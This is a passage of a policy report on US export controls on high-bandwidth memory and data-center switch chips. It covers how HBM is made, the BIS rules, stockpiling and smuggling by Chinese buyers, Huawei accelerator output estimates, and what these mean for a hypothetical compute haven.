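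The holes stop partway through the wafer, so the factory grinds down the back until it almost reaches the copper. A gentler "reveal etch" then exposes the ends of the vias. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven in thickness, and the etching tool has to compensate or it will expose some vias and miss others. The remaining wafer is thinner than most human hairs and warps easily.

The memory maker then cuts up the wafer, tests the dies and stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of them on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Tiny solder bumps usually join each die to the one below, and a resin fills the gaps. Nobody can repair a bad layer in the middle of a finished stack, so small error rates compound. If 99% of layers bond correctly, 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89). At 97% per layer, only 69% will, and each failed stack also wastes its good dies.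 A new producer could therefore know every step and still make HBM at a heavy loss.

Finally, a packaging plant mounts several stacks beside a logic chip. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, too many and too fine for an ordinary circuit board, so the plant usually places the chips on an interposer, a thin base with much finer wiring. The memory maker finishes its work before this step. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an article critical of the US controls, notes that this separation lets a government restrict HBM apart from the processor.

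The base die is also becoming harder to make. According to Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026), a German report on plans by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, HBM3E base dies are made with a DRAM process, but TSMC uses a 12-nanometer logic process for HBM4 and plans to use a 3-nanometer one for HBM5. This would give Taiwan some control over HBM supply too, although Samsung has its own logic factories.

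### Three makers with long order books

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports market tracker Counterpoint Research's figures for shares of revenue from all DRAM, of which HBM is only a part. In July to September 2026, Samsung had 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and CXMT, a Chinese company, 9%.

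The order is different for HBM alone. SK hynix had the largest share of HBM revenue and of the amount of memory shipped in the second quarter, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). But a Counterpoint director expects Samsung to lead in HBM share in 2027 because customers have responded well to its HBM4, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports.

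South Korea and the United States could therefore together stop most of the world's HBM supply. CXMT is the obvious candidate for a fourth supplier. It has grown by making ordinary DRAM, and a Counterpoint analyst quoted by Herald Business said the main question was how aggressively it would use the money from its stock market listing to expand into HBM and other advanced memory. A second factory in Beijing would bring it to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. If China stayed outside the coalition, a haven might eventually buy HBM there.

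For now, every buyer is short of memory. Counterpoint put third-quarter DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, although unit shipments rose only about 4% from the previous quarter. It expects supply to stay tight because the main new factories will not start production until 2028.

SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers covering at least half its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026), which cites the Korea Herald. That figure appears to cover all its memory, so the reserved share of its HBM could be higher or lower.

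Because of the shortage, the makers lose little by refusing to supply a haven. The shortage also suggests that the $600 per stack assumed earlier for the 100,000-accelerator site is too low. IT之家 reports an average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, the 288 gigabits in a 36-gigabyte stack would cost about $547 before any premium for stacking. Even at three times the assumed price, memory would be a small part of the site's cost.

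### What counts as HBM under the rule

BIS added ECCN 3A090.c to the control list for HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The density is the bandwidth of a stack divided by the area it covers. If the stack comes inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth and area of the package instead. The entry covers memory above the threshold even if it does not follow the industry's published HBM standards.

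BIS set the limit on bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth alone would let a designer use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For HBM3E, 1,024 connections at 9.2 gigabits a second give 1,178 gigabytes a second. The footprints in the table are assumptions based on typical stack sizes.

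| Generation | Speed per connection | Bandwidth | Assumed footprint | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Footprint that would bring density down to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2.0 Gb/s | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | 128 mm² |
| HBM2E | 3.6 Gb/s | 461 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 | 230 mm² |
| HBM3 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 110 mm² | 7.4 | 410 mm² |
| HBM3E | 9.2 Gb/s | 1,178 GB/s | 121 mm² | 9.7 | 589 mm² |

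Errors in the assumed footprints would not change the result, because an HBM3 stack would have to be almost four times its assumed size to fall outside the control. Stacks in accelerators often run below their rated speed, but the five in an H100 still average about 670 gigabytes a second each, or roughly 6 gigabytes a second per square millimeter.

Ordinary memory is far below the control threshold. A fast GDDR7 graphics memory chip delivers about 128 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimeter package, or about 0.8 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A haven that could not get HBM could build or buy accelerators that use GDDR7, but it would need about nine of the chips to match the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack.

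The entry covers HBM on its own, including stacks mounted on a base die, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by arguing that the base die contains logic circuits. It excludes packages that combine HBM with a logic chip if their main function is processing. BIS reasoned that ECCNs 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which control finished accelerators based on total processing performance or performance per unit area, were enough for those packages.

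BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which determines whether a memory factory in China can get US tools. The old definition covered DRAM with a feature size of 18 nanometers or less, so a factory could stay outside it and still increase memory density by stacking dies. The new definition covers DRAM with a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter, measured over the footprint of the whole stack. A single 24-gigabit die with an area of 110 square millimeters has a density of about 0.22, which is under the limit, but a stack of eight has a density of about 1.7.

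### Korean-made memory

Most HBM comes from South Korean companies, so a rule limited to American exports would have missed most of the supply. BIS therefore applied an existing foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or tools. A summary by the law firm Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), lists HBM as an addition to that rule's scope. A shipment from Samsung's factory in Korea to a customer in China can need a US license even though it never passes through the United States.

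In practice this should cover almost all HBM. In a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS presumed that any integrated circuit had been made with at least one US tool, because these tools are so common in chip factories. BIS exempted some exports of chipmaking equipment from partner countries with comparable powers, but it described no similar exemption for HBM.

### The exception for older memory

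Some companies outside China send HBM to packaging plants in China. To let them continue, BIS created an exception that allows certain shipments without an individual license. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, § 740.25 of the EAR, applies only to HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. On the figures in the table, HBM2 qualifies but HBM2E and everything newer do not. An HBM2E stack at full speed would need a footprint of about 140 square millimeters to qualify.

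The exporter must be based in the United States or a listed friendly country, with no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Sales to distributors do not qualify, and neither do sales where the packaging takes place in an embargoed country at a plant that also produces advanced chips.

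If a company from the United States or a friendly country runs the packaging site, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks in them. If an exporter sends 10,000 stacks and more than 100 are missing, it must resolve the discrepancy before sending the chips on or shipping more HBM to that designer or packaging site. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days. A loss of exactly 100 would not trigger these requirements, but the exporter would still have to record the count.

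The finished chips must also fall below the thresholds for controlled accelerators, with a narrow exception for work under a separate temporary license that ran until December 31, 2026. That license let companies send HBM of any density to embargoed countries for manufacturing if the resulting accelerators were for use outside those countries by companies from outside them. HBM built into other products, such as consumer electronics, could go to any country.

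### Which buyers need a license

HBM requires a license for fewer destinations than accelerators do. Sellers need one to ship HBM to Macau or to Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargoes. That group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Sellers also need a license to ship HBM anywhere else if they know that the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

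BIS applies a presumption of denial for buyers based in Macau or the embargoed countries, but a presumption of approval for a plant in China that belongs to a company from elsewhere, such as a Korean memory maker.

US license requirements cover more countries for finished accelerators than for HBM. Before November 2026, US rules already required licenses to export accelerators to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS deliberately did not apply this longer country list to HBM. According to its 2024 document, HBM can be shipped without a license to countries that are only on the longer list, unless another restriction on the end use, buyer or country applies.

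| Buyer | HBM on its own | Finished advanced accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, buying at home | License, usually refused | License |
| Plant in one of those places owned by a company from elsewhere | License, usually granted | License |
| Foreign subsidiary of a company from one of those places | License if the seller knows of the parent | License |
| Local company in another country on the 2024 accelerator list | No license | License |
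| Local company in a country on neither list | No license | No license, subject to the 2026 data center rule |

The last two rows matter most for a compute haven. If a haven is not under a US arms embargo and the buyers are its own companies, they could import HBM3E without a license unless BIS had named them or the haven was subject to other sanctions. To require a license for the whole country, BIS would have to add it to the rule, as it has already done with Macau, which is listed separately from the arms-embargo group. The amendment would be simple to draft, but the haven could start stockpiling HBM3E as soon as it expected one.

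### Changes since 2024

Later amendments have mostly concerned accelerators. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the accelerator entry in January and gave companies until March 14 to comment on the HBM rule. BIS corrected the entry in February. The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, would have required licenses for accelerators worldwide, but the government never enforced it.

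In November 2026, BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule and began requiring a license to send accelerators to any data center worldwide that gives companies from Macau or the embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculates the threshold at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control covers 3A090 items "other than 3A090.c", so it does not apply to HBM shipped on its own. The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which accelerators need licenses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions.

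Another part of the November rule does more to hinder a haven that wants to make its own accelerators. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes tighter terms for factories and packaging companies that handle advanced logic chips for designers BIS has not cleared. They must presume that such a chip is a controlled accelerator, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. Holland & Knight says these transfers need a license worldwide. It adds that only designers from Taiwan and two groups of US partner countries can qualify as "authorized", so others, even Israeli companies, need individual approval. A haven's designer might therefore find the memory easier to buy than the logic chip.

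### The gaps, and the case for them

AI Frontiers accepts that the HBM controls are having an effect but argues that they have significant gaps. It says that in the year after the rule, Chinese companies kept acquiring HBM through loopholes and bought tools to make it domestically.

The exclusion for packaged memory leaves room for one such loophole. A designer could put several HBM stacks beside a logic chip too slow to count as a controlled accelerator. If processing were the main function of the package, neither the HBM entry nor the accelerator entries would cover it. A buyer in China could import the packages and try to remove the stacks for use with better processors. BIS argues that the controls on the finished product are sufficient, which holds for fast accelerators but not for these packages. Removing the stacks without damaging them would be difficult, and the seller would still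 break the rules if it knowingly shipped to a barred end user.

BIS also gave four weeks' notice, announcing the rule on December 2, 2024, but not requiring exporters to comply with the HBM controls until December 31. Buyers could use that time to take delivery of as much memory as the makers would sell them.

The controls on chipmaking tools depend on technical thresholds. An etching tool that removes 6 micrometers of silicon a minute would fall outside the new entry's description of HBM etching tools, though another control might cover it. It would take a little over eight minutes to etch a hole 50 micrometers deep, compared with about seven for a tool at the threshold. That delay matters little to a manufacturer that cares more about having its own HBM than about cost.

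The short destination list creates a risk of diversion. A trading company in a country outside the arms-embargo group could buy HBM without a license and resell it in China. The resale would break US law, but the stacks are easy to hide. The 800,000 stacks for the 100,000-accelerator site would occupy about 63 liters without trays and protective packing, roughly the volume of a suitcase. Inspectors would do better to watch the plants where SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacks. The three companies sell mostly to a few large customers, and BIS requires exporters of controlled HBM to identify it on the commercial invoice.

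When BIS published the rules, it wrote that it had calibrated its controls since 2022 to affect advanced chip production without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains, and acknowledged that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. A broad ban on packaged HBM would reach many ordinary products. A longer destination list would be less disruptive, because few countries package accelerators.

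### What the rule means for a haven

The control has its strongest effect on a state that packages its own accelerators but cannot make its own HBM. BIS had China in mind, and wrote in 2024 that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM. A haven in the same position would need 8,000 working stacks to build even a thousand accelerators with eight stacks each, plus more to cover packaging losses. If BIS added the haven to its destination list, HBM makers would have to refuse to sell to it. How long the haven went without HBM would then depend on its stock and on whether CXMT or a smuggler could supply it.

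Most havens would find it easier to buy finished accelerators. 3A090.c does not cover those, so a coalition would have to rely on its accelerator controls. If the haven bought from a Chinese maker such as Huawei, the HBM rule would still matter, because a company that cannot get enough memory has fewer accelerators to export. How much that would limit a haven depends on how far the controls have cut Chinese output and on whether Chinese companies would sell scarce accelerators abroad while customers at home were still waiting.

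## What the memory controls did to Chinese AI chip output

Almost two years after the December 2024 rule, Chinese companies were making more accelerators than before, but many had slower memory, and prices were rising fast. Neither Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of accelerators, nor its suppliers publish the relevant figures, so most of the numbers are outside estimates.

### The stock built before the rule

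Chinese buyers stocked up in the four weeks between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025), which has the most detailed estimate, calculates that Samsung shipped 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in those four weeks. Other suppliers and indirect shipments brought the total to about 13 million. Samsung had memory to spare because it had struggled to win orders from Western accelerator makers, and its Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei. The 7 million stacks shipped in the four weeks would supply the 100,000-accelerator site almost nine times over, though with older and smaller stacks.

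AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million stacks but attributes all of them to Samsung. It counts 6 million bought during the nine months in which US officials signaled that controls were coming, and 7 million in the final month. It values those 7 million at over $1 billion, or roughly $150 a stack. The two accounts may share a source, so their agreement on the total is only weak evidence that it is correct.

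Huawei also had a stock of logic chips. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of US controls. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The dies would be enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs, and the HBM for about 1.6 million. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could then take over from TSMC as the supplier of logic dies, but no Chinese company could yet replace Samsung as the supplier of HBM. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025.

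Epoch AI later estimated that the same stock would last longer. It assumed that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B, which uses four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C, which uses eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks. If one package in five fails, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left. At the same failure rate, that is enough for another 280,000 910Cs (2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8). Epoch expected Huawei to use up the remainder during 2026.

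### Three forecasts for 2026

Patel and colleagues estimated China's HBM output from CXMT's factory capacity. In September 2025 CXMT could process about 250,000 memory wafers a month, but it had not installed the tools to turn much of that into HBM. The group expected China to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, and concluded that without smuggling China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

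AI Frontiers was more optimistic about Chinese production. In February 2026 it forecast about 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100, assuming eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield. That total follows only if "dies" means stacks (7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000). If it means single memory chips in eight-layer stacks, they would supply only about 77,000 accelerators. AI Frontiers calls its estimates highly uncertain.

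Epoch AI counted every kind of memory that Huawei could use, which led to a much higher figure of 1.5 million accelerators.

| Accelerator | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old Samsung stock, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
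| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The figure of 240,000 accelerators is the one to compare with the other two forecasts. Epoch started from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, and assumed that Huawei would get 75% of the output. At Epoch's assumed four stacks per 950DT, these accelerators would contain about a million HBM stacks. Adding the share for other Chinese designers would bring the total to roughly 1.2 million stacks, below Patel and colleagues' forecast and far below AI Frontiers'.

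Epoch converted Huawei's output to H100-equivalents. It estimates that a 950 does about half the work of an H100 and a 910C about 80%, so 1.5 million Ascends equal some 880,000 H100s. It expected Nvidia to sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

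A Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch also put Huawei's expected Ascend shipments at 1.5 million. If that is right, Patel and colleagues were wrong to expect falling output, but the extra units came mostly from the slower 950PR. The accelerators with HBM total 750,000, slightly fewer than the 800,000 Ascends that Epoch estimates Huawei made in 2025.

### Chinese memory in late 2026

CXMT's progress in the second half of 2026 supports the lower forecasts. It began risk production of HBM3E, a trial run before customers have approved the product, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Two Chinese accelerator designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

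In late October, Hong Kong's The Standard carried a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to process almost three times as much material as SK hynix for each good chip. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, and would cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT was still a month or two from limited production. If HBM wafers take five months to become finished accelerators, as Epoch assumes, those started in December would do so around May 2027.

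CXMT may have produced older HBM in the meantime. AI Frontiers wrote in February that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016. But as of late November, no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

Huawei's position is less clear. Downing reports that it is shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. The company has announced two proprietary designs, the cheaper HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and the faster HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. TrendForce puts their bandwidth at 1.6 and 4 terabytes a second per accelerator, respectively. Epoch thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, a low-power memory common in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

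Huawei's researchers have also designed a stack with twice as many data connections per unit area as the Korean products now in mass production, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*. They plan to present it at a conference in February 2027. Companies often present designs they cannot yet manufacture, and Bloomberg could not establish how far along this one was.

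Another report suggests that Huawei still depends on Korean memory. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship accelerator would largely use HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves (summarized in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Huawei would have no reason to ask if it had plenty of its own HBM. But The Information relied on unnamed sources, and Stan had not verified its account.

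### Ways around the control

Chinese companies have bought HBM through unofficial channels since the stock began to shrink. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Nobody has published reliable figures for the volume of this trade. According to Stan, TechRadar pointed out that the article gave no shipment figures or company names and mentioned no seizures. Samsung and SK hynix say they comply with the export rules, and GMX quotes SK hynix as saying that it ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020.

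Epoch estimated how much memory was smuggled by treating unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled memory and dividing it by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the estimate highly speculative. The broker's price for a 24-gigabyte stack works out to about $167 a gigabyte. If the distributors charged anything like that in 2026, the same revenue would represent far fewer stacks.

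Slower memory is the more reliable route because Huawei does not need a foreign supplier for it. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's request. The model handles many words at once at this stage, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. Generating the answer depends more on memory speed, so Huawei still needs HBM for that stage and keeps its scarce supply for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei has made it useful for prefill.

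### Prices

Chinese accelerators became more expensive as HBM grew scarcer. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, says Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. The report also says Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, but the company told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced an increase, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*.

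Memory could account for an increase of that size. Four HBM3E units at the broker's price would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the price of a 950DT. Whether Huawei pays close to that much depends on what share of its memory comes from unofficial sellers, and it doesn't disclose that share.

The higher price also makes Epoch's comparison with Nvidia too favorable to Huawei. Epoch assumed that the 950DT cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 cost $40,000, which gave Nvidia 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000, Nvidia's chip provides more than six times as much.

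### How much of the shortfall came from the rule

Patel and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to a lack of HBM. They estimate that with enough HBM for every available logic die, Huawei would have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026 instead of about 300,000. They also note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools (the machines that print circuits on wafers) or access to TSMC. This is good evidence that Chinese officials saw memory as the tightest limit.

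The 2025 estimate is less convincing. If Epoch is right that Huawei entered 2026 with 2.8 million unused stacks, it could have made about 280,000 more accelerators in 2025. Huawei may have been saving memory for 2026, in which case the rule was already affecting its decisions, or something else may have been holding back production.

The estimate of 5 million for 2026 is probably too high. It requires about 40 million memory stacks, three times the total stock that Chinese companies had built up, in a year when buyers everywhere were short of memory. Without the rule, Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia and others for much of this memory, and it would also have needed the logic chips. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not meet the demand for phone chips and AI chips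 at the same time.

Chinese buyers pay several times what others do for HBM, according to Reuters' sources. The worldwide shortage can explain higher prices everywhere but not that gap, which comes from the export control and what smugglers charge for the risk. The Shenzhen price is about seven times what the memory in a 36-gigabyte stack would cost at the average DRAM price. The export control changed little during the year in which the Shenzhen price rose, so the rise probably came from shrinking stocks and the general shortage, which made the existing barrier more costly.

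Equipment controls have probably done less to limit Chinese HBM production so far. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy advanced equipment from Japanese suppliers for making through-silicon vias. Low yields are also normal for a new producer. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT had enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, after which it would have trouble expanding. The controls could therefore have more effect just as CXMT tries to move from trials to volume production.

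Lithography controls have a clearer effect on the logic chips. Epoch compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total of about 100 times. Much of the per-gigabyte gap comes from Nvidia's access to denser manufacturing processes, so Huawei would remain far behind even if it fully succeeded at making HBM.

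Nvidia was already much larger than Huawei before the rule, so these ratios between the two companies do not measure the rule's effect. The rule probably reduced Huawei's 2026 output of HBM-equipped accelerators by several hundred thousand, but the true number depends on how much memory Huawei could have bought in a tight market.

### The denial period

China's denial period can be estimated as the time until a substitute is available minus the time its HBM stock lasts, both counted from December 31, 2024, when exporters had to comply. The substitute is Chinese HBM produced in volume. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that CXMT plans to expand capacity in 2027 and quotes a Counterpoint analyst calling the company's HBM "unproven at scale". Unless stated otherwise, the table uses mid-2027 as the assumed date of volume production.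 For Epoch's estimate of the stock, Huawei is assumed to have used HBM at an even pace from October 2024.

| Situation | Stock lasts | Substitute arrives after | Denial period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues' estimate of the stock | 12 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| Epoch's estimate of the stock | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Epoch's estimate, with volume production only at the end of 2027 | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |
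| Epoch's estimate, without the 7 million stacks shipped in the last four weeks | 7 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| Epoch's estimate, if slower memory is good enough | 18 months | 15 months | 0 months |

On these figures, the four weeks' notice cut the denial period almost in half, from 23 months to 12. The last row applies to work such as prefill. Huawei had the 950PR in mass production for that work by early 2026, before the HBM ran out.

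The formula treats supply as either present or absent, but Chinese output never stopped. During the gap Huawei had some smuggled HBM, a little Chinese HBM and a large supply of slower memory. China had fewer HBM accelerators during the denial period, and they were more expensive. CXMT had also begun developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, so part of the time needed to produce a substitute had passed before the rule took effect.

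### A haven with no memory industry

CXMT started with a large DRAM business and a stock of foreign tools, and it raised $8.6 billion in its July 2026 share listing. Even so, it will have taken about three years to reach volume production of HBM3E if it meets its 2027 target. A haven without a memory factory could not expect to be faster, so it would need stockpiled or smuggled HBM to make its own accelerators.

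Its needs would be much smaller than China's, however. The 800,000 stacks for the 100,000-accelerator site are about 11% of what Samsung shipped to China in the last four weeks, or roughly three days' shipments at that rate. A coalition would therefore have to announce and enforce its rule on the same day.

Smuggling could supply a small site but probably not a large one. At $4,000 a stack, the memory for 1,000 accelerators with eight stacks each would cost $32 million. For 100,000 accelerators it would cost $3.2 billion, about a quarter of the estimated cost of the whole site. Quantity would be a bigger obstacle than price. The 80,000 accelerators that Epoch attributes to smuggled HBM in 2026 contain about 320,000 stacks, less than half of the 800,000 that the larger site needs, and the haven would have to compete with Chinese companies for them.

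A haven that wanted finished Chinese accelerators would find them scarce. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that Ascend output fell far short of Chinese demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full push into overseas markets, according to 虎嗅网. Matching the arithmetic speed of 100,000 Rubin accelerators would take about 500,000 Ascend 910C chips, more than Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing could still decide to supply a haven first, but Chinese AI companies would then wait longer for their own chips.

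The shortage does little to prevent a small haven. A thousand 910C chips would cost about $16 million at the September price and make up less than 0.1% of Huawei's estimated output for the year. At peak speed, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about fifteen days.

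## Network switches and switch chips

The memory controls would barely affect a haven that bought finished accelerators, but it would still have to buy scale-out switches, which do not come with the racks. The 100,000-accelerator site needs about 6,000 switches, including those for storage and management. American companies design the fastest chips for these switches and one Taiwanese company makes them, so the United States and Taiwan could cut off new supplies almost alone. But slower chips can do the same work if the builder uses more of them.

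### What a switch chip does

Data crosses a network in packets, short blocks that each carry a destination address. A switch chip receives a packet at one port, reads the address, looks up which port leads there and sends the packet on. If that port is busy, the chip holds the packet briefly in its memory. In an AI cluster, hundreds of accelerators may send data to the same place at once, so the chip also has to spread traffic over parallel paths and signal senders to slow down before its memory overflows.

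Makers rate a switch chip by its total capacity, which is the number of ports times the speed of each. Tomahawk 6, which the American company Broadcom began shipping in June 2025, handles 102.4 terabits per second. Operators can divide this into 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second or into fewer, faster ports. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* gives a limit of 128K accelerators in a two-tier network, which matches the earlier formula (512²/2 = 131,072). Halving the number of ports cuts the limit to a quarter, and a cluster above the limit needs a third tier.

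The number of tiers and the chip's capacity together give a quick estimate of how many switches a cluster needs. A two-tier network uses three switch ports for each accelerator link, and a third tier adds two more. So:

number of switches ≈ (3 for two tiers, 5 for three) × total accelerator bandwidth ÷ chip capacity

The example site has 100,000 accelerators at 1.6 terabits per second each, or 160,000 terabits per second in total. With Tomahawk 6, the estimate is 3 × 160,000 ÷ 102.4 ≈ 4,700 switches. The earlier count of 5,176 is higher because 100,000 accelerators do not quite fill the upper tier.

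### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Builders of scale-out networks choose between InfiniBand, which came from supercomputing, and Ethernet. An InfiniBand port sends data only when the port at the other end has reported free memory, so congestion delays packets but does not cause the network to drop them. Nvidia, which acquired the InfiniBand specialist Mellanox in 2020, is in practice the only maker of current InfiniBand switches.

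Ethernet is the standard in offices and ordinary data centers, and many companies make it. A traditional Ethernet switch drops packets when its memory fills up, and the sender must resend them, which can delay a whole training step. Makers have improved Ethernet's performance by adding flow control and by letting one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the second machine's processor.

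Ethernet has quickly overtaken InfiniBand in the networks that join accelerators. Its share of switch sales there rose from below 20% in mid-2023 (Lightwave, *Ethernet maintains a lead over InfiniBand in the AI race*) to more than two-thirds in 2025 (Telecom Ramblings), according to the research firm Dell'Oro. Dell'Oro's Sameh Boujelbene attributes the shift to larger clusters and scarce supply, which make buyers want more than one vendor. InfiniBand sales are still growing, and insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) links a surge in them to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators.

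A coalition could stop InfiniBand sales with an order to one company, but that would achieve little, because the haven could use Ethernet, as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do.

Scale-up switches are harder to buy separately. Customers can get the switch chips for NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, only inside complete racks or on the eight-accelerator boards that server makers build into their machines. A haven with accelerators from another source would need different scale-up equipment, and Broadcom sells Tomahawk 6 for this too. insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025) lists a scale-up group of 512 accelerators connected by a single layer of switches. An export control on Tomahawk 6 would thus affect both kinds of network.

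### Who designs and makes the chips

The companies that sell switches often don't design the chips in them. Revenue figures from IDC, a market research firm, cover finished switches. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) reports that companies spent $10.0 billion on Ethernet switches for data centers in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia had 21.5% of that and Arista 20.7%. Cisco's data center sales work out to about 18%.

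These shares vary widely from quarter to quarter. Nvidia had 25.9% in the second quarter of 2025 (IDC, 2025) but 11.6% in the third (Butler and Jirovsky, 2025). That makes IDC's claim that Nvidia took first place "for the first time" in 2026 doubtful. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Commanding Lead In Datacenter Ethernet Switching* had already put Nvidia far ahead of Cisco and Arista in the second quarter of 2025.

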